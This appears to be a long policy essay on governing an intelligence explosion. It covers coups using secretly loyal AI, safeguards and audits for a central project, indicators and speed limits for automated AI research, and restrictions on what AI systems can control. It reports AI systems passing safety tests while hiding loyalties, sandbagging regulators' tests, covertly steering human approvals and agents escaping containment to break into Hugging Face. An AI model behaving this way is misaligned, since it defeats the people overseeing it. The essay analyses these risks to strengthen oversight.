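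The danger then depends on whom the systems obey. If they follow the president or the head of the project, that person has a workforce that will never mutiny. Someone with control over training could also give the systems a secret loyalty. The systems would pass their safety tests and behave normally until they held important positions, such as control of military robots. Once AI systems were building their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on without that person's help.

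AI systems could be more dependable accomplices than people. A developer can test an AI system in millions of simulated situations and retrain it whenever it hesitates, while a general can't find out in advance exactly which officers would refuse to fire on a crowd.

Plotters would also need to defeat anyone who resisted, and they could use AI that nobody else had. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about exclusive access to superhuman abilities in cyberattacks, weapons design, strategic planning and persuasion. During an intelligence explosion, a project could get that advantage by keeping its newest systems to itself for a few months. Its leaders might then build influence gradually and attempt an open coup only when they were sure to win.

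The plotters would then need less cooperation to stay in power. Most dictators still depend on people to work, pay taxes and staff the police, so strikes and mass protests can bring them down. If AI systems and robots did most of this work, a general strike would achieve very little. But the plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to trust AI systems with enormous power and would have few people left to check those systems. Any system with goals of its own could exploit this.

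All of this requires much more capable AI than exists today, and armies still consist mainly of people. But the early steps would be hard to recognise, because replacing staff with AI looks the same whether or not anyone later abuses it.

A company could attempt a coup as well. Gibbons compares the heads of frontier companies to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, because their decisions too could eventually harm millions. But Forethought thinks a single project would increase the danger. The project would have no rival with the expertise to discover a secret loyalty, and no commercial need to sell its best systems. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

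### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether governments should centralise AI development, and leaves the concentration of power for others to study. The paper's seven safety features are mainly meant to prevent accidents. Any employee could stop a training run immediately, much as any Toyota worker can stop the production line, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. Technical teams would report to the leadership every quarter, whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list.

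For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the American system for sending critical intelligence to the president, which cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The project would also have separate teams for auditing and for estimating risk, a division to prepare for diplomatic crises, and a programme to develop ways of verifying treaties. It would set firm limits on what AI systems could do in its own research.

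A board of civilian experts would have the final say. It would vote before a training run, after the main part of the run, before staff used the model, and before the model received new permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. The most important decisions would require a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project to need pauses, because nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's.

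One model for the board's membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from the same party. If the AI board needed four votes out of five to approve a dangerous step, no party could approve one by itself. But a president could leave the opposition's seats empty, so Congress would have to require a minimum number of members for a vote.

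An explosion would severely strain these arrangements. Under Chan and colleagues' assumptions, software efficiency would double about every two weeks once progress was ten times as fast as today, so each quarterly report would cover at least six doublings. The board could still take as long as it liked over each decision, because the project would have to wait for its vote. The board would lose control if the project stopped waiting, or if board members could no longer understand what they were approving.

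| Safeguard | How it helps | How it could fail in a fast-moving project |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | Stops the project from advancing without a vote | Members may need the project's own AI to understand the evidence |
| Emergency pauses by staff | Let the people closest to a problem stop work | Few human staff may remain |
| Rules against helping with a coup | Make AI systems refuse illegal orders | Whoever controls training can remove them |
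| Audits for secret loyalties | Find hidden goals before officials rely on a system | Auditors may have to use tools from the project they are auditing |
| Several suppliers for critical government systems | Prevent one developer from controlling them all | Only one developer exists |

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend the last three of these. Using several suppliers is probably the hardest for a leader to get round, but it is impossible with a single project. A merged project could still use dual control. Gibbons notes that some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and a project could apply the same rule to changes in its models' instructions. But this assumes both people remain independent and neither can replace the other.

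Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it had become extremely powerful, and has not seen a convincing answer. Its most promising suggestion is to limit the central project to the main training and safety testing. The project would give several private companies models almost as good as its best, which the companies could adapt and sell. Courts, journalists and opposition parties would then have capable AI of their own, and auditors could use tools from outside the project. But the models could be stolen from any of these companies as well as from the project, so this safeguard gives up some of the security that justified the merger.

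The safeguards would therefore be strongest early on, while the project still needed many people and outsiders could understand its work. They might not last through a long period when only the project's AI systems could judge what its other AI systems were doing.

### Deliberately spreading development out

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel proposes running AGI on a worldwide network of computers with no central owner, rather than putting development in a single project. In 2012, Goertzel had discussed building a slightly superhuman "AI Nanny" to watch over humanity and delay more dangerous AI.

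Goertzel argues that neither openness nor central control is safe in itself. The answer depends on seven conditions, which Goertzel calls "hinges":

- whether AGI needs a huge data centre
- whether people can see what it is doing
- how suddenly it improves
- whether someone can copy it and use it alone
- whether a shared network stays ahead of such copies
- whether AI helps attackers more than defenders
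- whether the people in charge are competent and well-intentioned

With his own system, Hyperon, Goertzel is trying to make most of these conditions favourable. It combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve through trial and error. He says that people can read its chains of reasoning, which is hard to do with an ordinary language model, and that it can run on ordinary computers. If AGI works this way, governments will have no giant data centre to seize or inspect, and nobody will be able to enforce a monopoly or a pause.

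The proposal would still make copying less dangerous. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safety training and run it alone. In Goertzel's network, much of the intelligence would come from many AI agents constantly interacting and updating shared knowledge. A stolen copy of the code would lack those connections and fall behind. Thousands of independent participants could also look for attacks and correct them.

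The main objection is that this would greatly increase the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. If one person in a million would release a deadly virus given the means, a network of 100 million users would include about a hundred such people. Goertzel concedes that a group with AI only a tenth as capable as the whole network might be able to design a biological weapon. Such a group would need an advantage in just one field, and nobody could recall a virus after its release. A wealthy state might also rebuild the network's abilities for itself, and the largest investors might take over its governance. Goertzel considers these problems unsolved but doesn't think secrecy would solve them either.

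Goertzel's argument also depends on Hyperon matching the leading AI systems without big data centres, which it has not done so far. If scale remains as important as it has been, companies with big data centres will stay well ahead of Hyperon, and governments will still have those data centres to inspect. His argument would be much stronger if a comparable system ran on ordinary computers, because a legal monopoly would then be almost impossible to enforce.

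A network with no owner would be hard for a dictator to capture, but also hard to stop. A flaw in its shared knowledge could reach every participant, and nobody would have the authority to switch the network off. In a company or a government project, somebody can at least withdraw the chips.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends a more moderate kind of decentralisation. Democratic countries would share the data centres and the chip supply chain, and many people and organisations would have access to frontier AI. Inspectors would still have only a limited number of sites to visit, and no single government could easily take everything. Forethought suggests combining several projects with a central body that must approve the training of any much more capable system. That body could refuse a dangerous training run without having an AI it could use to stage a coup. But it would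 have to learn what each company was doing with its unreleased models, and its power over training would not by itself control how a company used a model it had already built.

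## Early warning and speed limits inside AI companies

A body that must approve the training of more capable AI systems needs to know what companies are doing with the systems they already have. With that knowledge, governments could also limit an intelligence explosion without running AI research themselves, by watching for the feedback loop to start and then capping its speed under rules agreed beforehand.

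In an early warning system with speed limits, an AI company measures an indicator, such as the share of its research that AI systems do, and reports the figure. An outside auditor checks it. If the figure is above an agreed threshold, a regulator takes an agreed action, such as capping how fast the company may improve its systems. The whole system fails if any one of these steps is weak.

### Signs that the loop has started

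*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators and assesses how easily companies could collect each one. The table shows four that are directly relevant to the start of an intelligence explosion.

| Indicator | How a company would measure it | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Rate how far AI systems have automated each type of task | Ratings are partly subjective, and one remaining human task can hold up all the others |
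| Pace of efficiency gains | Compare the compute needed to reach the same test score this year and last year | The gains may come from larger training runs, with no help from automated research |
| Division of spending between people and compute | Divide the cost of research compute by total research spending | The share also rises when chips get more expensive or training runs get bigger |
| Incidents | Count and grade attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments, manipulate tests or hide misbehaviour | Systems may avoid detection, and an apparent attempt may be a misunderstood instruction |

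Spending is the easiest to measure, because companies already track it for budgets and taxes. But a rise in compute's share of research spending doesn't necessarily mean that research is being automated. Suppose a company's research budget rises from $4 billion to $10 billion, while wages stay at $1 billion and compute makes up the rest. Compute's share goes from 75% to 90%, whether the extra money paid for automated researchers or for one enormous training run. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately what they spend on staff, on compute for experiments and on compute for running AI researchers. These figures would also improve estimates of the returns to research effort.

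Most of the indicators measure automation that has already happened. Tests of AI systems' research skills can give earlier warning, but they become less informative as the systems approach the maximum score. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low that month, but with less confidence, because its models were scoring near the top of its best tests.

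An indicator may also barely move at the most important moment. If choosing what to study were the last task left to people, automating it would add little to the share of work done by AI but could greatly speed up progress. Staff numbers are no better a guide. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that companies might hire more researchers shortly before full automation, because the remaining human work would become more valuable.

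Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so the same paper suggests that governments could collect it in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would give poor warning of a speedup at a single company. If one of three equally fast companies quadrupled its pace while the others stayed the same, the industry average would only double. A regulator therefore needs figures for each company, even if the public sees only the average.

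### Who checks the work and who decides

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, 2026) argues that measures of how much work AI does will soon stop being informative, because AI already writes nearly all the code at some companies. It recommends concentrating on reviewing the work and making the important decisions, two jobs that companies have not fully handed over to AI.

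People already review very little AI activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in a thousand, people see at most about one in a million. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing this arrangement by planting faults, such as code with a hidden way in for attackers, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the staff. American airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray displays.

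They would also measure how long people take to respond to a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. A sudden rise in these delays could be a sign to a government that a company was losing control. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reading 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take almost two years. A company would presumably work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough.

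Each company would publish a list of decisions reserved for people, such as starting a large training run, using a new model internally or weakening the monitoring. But human approval may be a weak safeguard. In 86% of cases in one Anthropic trial, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore also plant bad proposals and count how many the human decision-makers reject.

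Pistillo and colleagues also warn that an average can hide a complete feedback loop. AI systems now lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research. That could mean that people are involved in every line of research, or that AI runs a few lines from start to finish. The second situation would be much closer to an intelligence explosion. They want companies to identify every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks.

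### Actions agreed in advance

Chan and colleagues suggest several ways a government could respond to a warning. The mildest is to set conditions for continued development or deployment. A company might have to monitor its automated research more closely, consult more widely, let an independent body evaluate each new system before the company's staff use it, or accept resident supervisors.

A stronger measure is to cap how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a cap is awkward to enforce because researchers can't undo a discovery that would push capabilities past it. The regulator can only stop the company from using the discovery in its next model until the next period begins. Unused discoveries could then all take effect when the cap ended, a small version of Plan A's "dry tinder" problem.

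The regulator could also pause particular workloads, such as an automated team that is redesigning the company's training methods, while customers continue to use its products. Data-centre operators would have to help, and they would need a way to recognise the workload, since an AI agent improving a training program may look much like one repairing the billing system. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose software that labels each computing job by its purpose. A company would have to install and test it before any emergency.

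Companies can pause work when they want to. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after about 1,200 of its agents gained unauthorised internet access during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI chose to pause after a public embarrassment, while a speed limit would have to work on a company that had suffered no accident and wanted to continue.

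### A trigger with numbers

Suppose a law requires each frontier company to report every quarter the ratio of its current pace of efficiency gains to its pace just before it fully automated its research. The company has a month to file. If the ratio is 2 or more, auditors take two months to check it, and then the regulator acts.

In the earlier calculation, a company's pace reaches twice its starting value ten months after full automation, four times at 15 months and ten times at 18. A quarterly figure lags behind the current pace because it is an average. The company would report 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6 times its starting pace for the first three quarters and 2.1 times for the fourth, which ends at month 12. The regulator would act at month 15. The table compares this with other versions of the rule.

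| Version of the rule | Month when the regulator acts | Pace by then | Progress since the pace doubled, in months at the starting pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly figures filed within two weeks, action without an audit | 11.5 | 2.4× | 3 |
| Quarterly figures, action as soon as the company files | 13 | 2.9× | 7 |
| Quarterly figures, action after the audit | 15 | 4× | 14 |
| The same, but the company understates its pace by a quarter | 18 | 10× | 32 |

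In the last row, the company reports 1.6 for the fourth quarter when the true figure is 2.1, so the reported figure doesn't cross the threshold until the next report. The regulator loses three months, during which the company makes as much further progress as would have taken a year and a half at the starting pace.

A more sensitive alarm would go off by mistake more often. If each quarterly report had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a doubling, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year across three companies would be 46%. The regulator could wait for two high reports in a row, which would reduce that chance to about 3% if the errors were independent. But in a real explosion, the regulator would then act at month 18 instead of month 15, and by then the pace would be ten times its starting value. And if the error came from a flawed method, the second report would probably repeat it.

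The harm from a false alarm depends on what the regulator does. Stopping all of a company's research during the two-month audit would use up most of the roughly three-month lead that American companies have over Moonshot. It would also delay any useful products of that research, and officials might hesitate the next time. A cap at twice the starting pace would do much less harm. A company whose true pace was only 1.3 times its starting pace could carry on as before. Even if the regulator enforced the cap with the same faulty measurements, the company just couldn't speed up much further until the audit ended.

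The two measures therefore work best in sequence. The cap could begin automatically when the company files its report at month 13, and the regulator could order a pause only if the auditors confirm the figure. In a real explosion, the cap would limit the company to four months of progress during the audit instead of almost seven.

### What the law requires now

Existing laws only partly cover internal deployment, which is a company's use of AI systems for its own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the rules as they stood in January 2026.

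| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state a confidential summary every quarter | The same duties, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Companies that sign must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release |
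| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report even if the company never releases the model |
| What regulators do not routinely receive | The test results behind the summaries | The test results behind the summaries | A detailed report on a model, until the company puts it on the market |

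Kwon and Casper found three gaps, one of which is that it is unclear what the laws cover. Both states require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. In Europe, an unreleased model probably falls under the rules once a company builds it into a working system, though that depends on how courts read several provisions together.

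Another gap is that the laws are written for products that stay the same between assessments. A company might assess a system in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the system could be far more capable, but the company itself decides whether any of those changes was large enough to report.

Regulators also can't independently find out what AI systems exist inside a company. Internal systems don't generate the user complaints, academic tests and press coverage that provide evidence about products on sale. New York makes large developers register every two years, so officials know whom to ask but not what systems those developers have. California has no register, but its law, unlike New York's, protects employees who report dangers.

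The quarterly summaries could include the figure needed for the hypothetical trigger. None of the laws Kwon and Casper studied requires that figure or sets a pace at which a regulator must slow the company down. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as doing work the company relies on, or on a simple quantity, such as the total compute spent running it. The quantity would be easier to verify but might not measure the danger very well.

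Legislators have begun to fill some of these gaps. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California passed a law on independent verification organisations in September, and in November a state agency recommended mandatory reports on levels of automation. Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal officials emergency powers over AI. Federal legislation could also remove protections. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a leaked Anthropic draft based on the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he was unsure whether it was better than no law.

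### What METR could establish at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 was a partial trial of the reporting, audit and threshold links. It began with a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They also thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Outsiders working only from a company's documents can therefore find weak points in its argument, but they can't check whether the documents are accurate.

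METR had much better access for its study of automated research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

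The estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. A legal trigger set at 2 would therefore be met under some methods but not others. The choice of baseline matters as much. Pistillo and colleagues note that METR compared Anthropic's present pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. A law that used those months as its baseline might already apply to Anthropic, while one that used today's pace would not apply until the pace doubled again.

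Anthropic has its own threshold, and the dispute about it shows how hard such thresholds are to apply. In early 2026, the company's safety policy defined the threshold as two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in a single year. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The private version of the report said it was plausible that the speed had more than doubled. METR calculated a 1.97-fold increase from one of the company's leading indicators.

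METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Outsiders can therefore publicly disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a warning threshold, but METR could not show readers why it disagreed. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A planned check of how much compute Anthropic devoted to safety was also dropped midway through the study.

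In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR, one such evaluator, is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its permission at any time. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic suggests that it can reach unwelcome conclusions despite those ties. The objection that Anthropic has authority over METR is harder to answer, because Anthropic can tell METR which findings to leave out, which a bank can't do with its supervisor.

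The last step has hardly been tested. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic expects it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The company is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

### Gaming the indicators

A company that expects a high figure to bring restrictions has a reason to report a low one. It could classify an AI agent's work as human work because an employee approved it, or move automated research to a subsidiary that the rules don't cover. It could also train its models to do badly on regulators' tests. Companies seeking investors may instead exaggerate how much their AI does, so regulators can't assume that every figure is too low.

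Several indicators are harder to fake than one. If a company reported no increase in automation while its bill for running in-house AI agents quadrupled, it would have to explain why. Cloud providers keep their own records of that bill, which gives auditors a source outside the company. Employees could also reveal a deception, if enough of them remained to notice it. Kwon and Casper propose fines proportional to a company's revenue, personal liability for executives who lie, and a ban on releasing new products until the company complies.

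Honest companies can also be wrong about themselves. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic took eleven months to discover a gap in the filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse. During an explosion, AI systems would produce many of the records and do most of the monitoring, so a faulty or deceptive system could corrupt the indicators without any person intending it. Planted faults would help detect this, because auditors know in advance what the monitoring should find.

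### Pauses that favour one company

A regulator that can pause research could abuse that power by choosing whose research to pause, as Chan and colleagues warn. The US administration has already decided which customers may use certain new models, and it could easily go on to decide which developers may train them. Officials could also favour a company covertly by auditing it in two weeks and its rival in three months. During an intelligence explosion, that difference might decide which of them led the industry.

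The best protection against officials misusing speed limits is a rule that leaves them few choices. The law could set every frontier company's cap by the same published formula, give them all the same audit deadline, end each pause after a fixed period unless a court extends it, and let companies appeal quickly. But companies can game a published formula more easily than a regulator's judgement, and no formula will anticipate every danger. Legislators could ease this trade-off by making the cap automatic and reserving judgement for pauses, which would need the agreement of auditors whom the government can't dismiss.

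Even an impartial rule affects companies differently. Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader at today's pace of progress. A three-month pause that applied only to companies above a certain capability would let the follower catch up. If the pause applied to both, the gap would stay the same, but a company in another country might overtake them. There would therefore be pressure to relax a domestic speed limit unless foreign developers accepted a similar one, which would require the international verification described earlier.

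### RAND's case for keeping options open

Governments would have to build this system before knowing whether an explosion is coming. In 2026 the RAND Corporation advised the United States to fund such preparations without yet committing to one plan for superintelligence. Clark (2026) summarises this "Freedom of Action" strategy in *Import AI 473*. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped write the September paper on intelligence explosions.

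The strategy has four parts. The government would invest in AI safety and in sharing the benefits of AI. It would develop ways to see what the most advanced systems can do, verify agreements and train regulators. It would update its national security agencies. Finally, it would help citizens, companies and officials respond to a crisis, partly through emergency plans.

RAND compares seven strategies that the country might eventually choose:

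- dominating AI development and suppressing rivals
- developing superintelligence jointly with other countries, including China
- preparing for AI through voluntary commitments, testing and incident reports
- seeking a verified global halt
- halting at home and preventing other countries from continuing, by force if necessary
- building protected settlements where some people could survive
- letting markets and competition produce safety as AI develops

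The right choice depends on five unknowns: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether governments can suppress AI programmes. RAND favours strategies that buy time and build defences if the danger is close, but the case for moving quickly is stronger if it is distant.

Early warning is valuable under this approach because it directly addresses the first unknown, and a government that wanted a halt would need much the same information as one that wanted to stay ahead. It also costs fairly little compared with the strategies themselves. But a government can't preserve every option by waiting. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose assumes that AI systems have not yet automated much of AI research, and each quarter without reliable figures makes it harder to know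 whether that is still true.

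## Limiting what fast-improving systems can reach

A speed limit on AI research requires an agreed measure of progress, and METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method. Governments and companies can avoid this problem by limiting the actions an AI system may take, the secrets it can read and the equipment it can operate, instead of limiting how capable it becomes. For example, a laboratory might let an AI system design any number of molecules but have a chemist approve each one before a machine makes it.

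### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, justifies putting these restrictions ahead of limits on intelligence by dividing a system's competence (its ability to have large effects on the world) into intelligence, knowledge and control.

Intelligence here means skill at choosing which hypotheses to test. Given the same information and computing budget, a more intelligent system proposes more hypotheses that turn out to be right. Knowledge is the relevant information that a system can use without running new experiments or breaking into anything. Control is the set of actions that its permissions, tools and physical access allow. Luuk scores each from 0 to 1 and combines them:

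competence = IKC + KC + C

IKC represents new discoveries, which require all three. KC represents established procedures, which a system can follow without much intelligence if it has the instructions. C alone represents raw authority. Luuk gives the example of Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity without modern algebra and centuries of measurements. By contrast, rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they inherited an autocratic state.

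Since control (C) appears in every term of the formula, halving a system's control halves its competence. A system with perfect intelligence, a knowledge score of 0.5 and a control score of 0.2 has a competence of 0.4. Halving its intelligence lowers its competence to 0.35, while halving its control lowers it to 0.2. Control has this larger effect because of how the formula is built. Luuk describes the formula as a way of keeping the different routes to impact separate, and does not present it as a measured law.

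### What a fast catastrophe would require

An intelligent system might also use its abilities to gain knowledge or control that nobody gave it. Luuk therefore lists the conditions under which a superintelligent system would cause a catastrophe fast, meaning within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs already or lacks some of it.
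3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over something dangerous.
5. Its knowledge and control together are enough to cause a catastrophe.
6. It soon uses them to cause one.

Keeping dangerous information secret would help block conditions 2 and 3, and requiring authorisation for dangerous actions would help block condition 4. Neither measure rules out an accident or a slower catastrophe.

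Limiting what a system can reach gives the strongest protection when the system would have to invent something physical. There are about 10³³ molecules that might work as drugs. Making a promising one takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Reasoning can suggest what to look for, but the evidence may come much later. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. The protection is much weaker if a dangerous machine already exists and is poorly secured, or if the system can do the damage entirely through computers.

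### The advantage of choosing well

Luuk also calculates how much faster a more intelligent system could make discoveries. In the model, an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, which always succeeds. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r, the share of hypotheses that are productive. Here β and r have different meanings than in the returns-to-research model.

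The chance that a test succeeds is therefore β + (1−β)r. On average, an agent needs 1 divided by that chance to get one success, so an agent with skill β₁ is faster than an agent with skill β₂ by a factor of

M = (β₁ + (1−β₁)r) / (β₂ + (1−β₂)r)

The table gives the results for β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.1.

| Share of hypotheses that are productive (r) | Tests per success at β = 0.1 | Tests per success at β = 0.9 | Advantage (M) |
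|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.7× |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.10 | 4.8× |
| 1% | 9.2 | 1.11 | 8.3× |
| Approaching 0 | 10 | 1.11 | 9× |

As r approaches 0, random guesses stop helping and M approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9. Luuk concludes that the advantage of intelligence is capped by the ratio of the two skill levels, no matter how hard the task is.

This cap offers limited reassurance because it stays at 9 only if the weaker agent finds the best hypothesis in a tenth of its attempts, even when that hypothesis is one of a billion. On a very hard problem, a real researcher might almost never choose well. If the weaker agent's β were 0.0009, the lowest value Luuk tested, the cap would be 1,000. Regulators can't use the formula to predict how large the advantage would be without knowing β for actual people and AI systems.

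### What the simulation found

Luuk tested the argument in a simulation in which an agent tests hypotheses one at a time. There are 100 real hypotheses, some of them confirmed at the start, and most scenarios also contain useless ones. Confirming a hypothesis can change the value of the rest and make new ones testable, much as one technology makes another possible. The agent stops when no real hypotheses remain within reach. Luuk ran the simulation 100 times for each combination of six scenarios and five levels of agent skill, for a total of 3,000 runs.

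A test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 units in the physical ones. Two scenarios add ten chokepoints, steps that need outside authorisation to proceed, at the hypotheses that the most other hypotheses depend on. A test at a chokepoint takes 20 times as long as usual in the digital case and five times as long in the physical case.

| Scenario | Confirmed at the start | Useless hypotheses per real one | Time at β = 0.1 | Time at β = 0.9 | Advantage |
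|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22 | 12 | 1.8× |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 98 | 13 | 7.5× |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| Digital with chokepoints | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

A large advantage does not necessarily mean rapid progress. Between "Connecting the dots" and "Disaster waiting to happen", the stronger agent's advantage rises from 1.8 to 7.5 because the weaker agent wastes more time on useless hypotheses, not because the stronger one gets faster.

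In the digital case, chokepoints reduced the stronger agent's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk's claim that they slow intelligent agents disproportionately is true in relative terms, since the stronger agent took 4.9 times as long as before and the weaker one only 1.6 times as long. But the stronger agent lost less time, 41 units compared with 56 for the weaker one. It also finished sooner with chokepoints than the weaker one did without them.

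Physical testing had the largest effect. Even a perfect chooser, with a β of 1, needed 902 units of time in the physical case, about 95 times the 9.4 it needed in the digital case.

### What the model takes for granted

The 95-fold slowdown follows almost directly from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one, however intelligent the agent is. Luuk calls this the model's strongest assumption and accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, although someone would first have to build and check the instruments. If the stronger agent could run each test in a third of the time, a ninefold advantage would become 27-fold.

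No agent's β rises during a run, either. Luuk says that the simulation still captures self-improvement on a small scale, because confirming one hypothesis can open up many others. But in an intelligence explosion the researchers would become more capable or more numerous, which the model leaves out. Its agents also cannot get round chokepoints. On the other hand, authorisation in the simulation is always granted after a delay, while a real official could refuse it.

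The simulation does not clearly support Luuk's priorities either. In the digital case, adding chokepoints made the stronger agent 4.9 times slower, but reducing its β to 0.1 would have made it 8.6 times slower. In the physical case, the slowdowns were 1.9 times and 8.9 times. Longer delays at the chokepoints could make them more effective than reducing β, so the comparison depends heavily on numbers that Luuk chose.

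Luuk accepts that less intelligent agents make slower progress in every scenario and defends the priorities on practical grounds. Nobody could reduce a system's intelligence in time if it were improving very quickly, and if it were improving slowly, restrictions on knowledge and control would have time to work too. Companies also want intelligent systems because they are useful, so if one company held back, another would probably continue. This point applies almost as well to restrictions on control, since Luuk concedes that companies also want to give their systems broad permissions and remove steps that cause delay.

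### When the work is purely digital

The restrictions are weakest in purely digital work, which includes most AI software research. Luuk concedes that a system may be able to turn what it learns there into control as quickly as it tests ideas. A financial transfer, or a change to a cloud system by someone with the right password, can take effect before anyone notices. Luuk proposes putting "physics in the loop" by making the most important digital actions depend on something slower and separate, such as a physical key or the approval of several people.

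These delays could be much longer than in the simulation, where one approval took as long as 20 tests. If a digital test took a minute and approval took a day, one approval would take as long as 1,440 tests.

In AI research, the start of a training run would be a natural point to require approval. If a run takes three months and independent reviewers need two weeks to approve it, approval lengthens each cycle of improvement by about 15%. If AI systems cut the run to one week, the same two-week review would triple the cycle's length. Requiring approval would also give the cycle a minimum length, which by Ord's proof rules out infinite growth. But a company could make larger improvements in each cycle, or improve the software around a model without starting a new run.

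Chokepoints and other restrictions also depend on a system staying where its developers put it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that isolation can fail even at a leading company. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident for METR, called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Cotra expects agents to be much more capable in six months and, if they still have the same motives, to try their hardest to find holes in the security.

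Luuk considers an extreme case in which every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligent agent would find. Restricting what the agent could control would then be futile, and safety would depend entirely on whether it had acceptable goals. Luuk doubts that this is inevitable, because the agent would have to find the flaw, have enough access to exploit it and act before anyone responded. This argument is reasonable for a well-designed system with alert defenders, but less convincing for AI companies during an intelligence explosion, when the agents would keep improving and might also do much of the monitoring.

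### Permissions are expanding

Companies and individual users are giving AI agents more control. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 publicly available tools that connect agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Much of the increase came from general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Such tools are hard to restrict to one purpose. The share of new tool packages made with AI assistance also rose, from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

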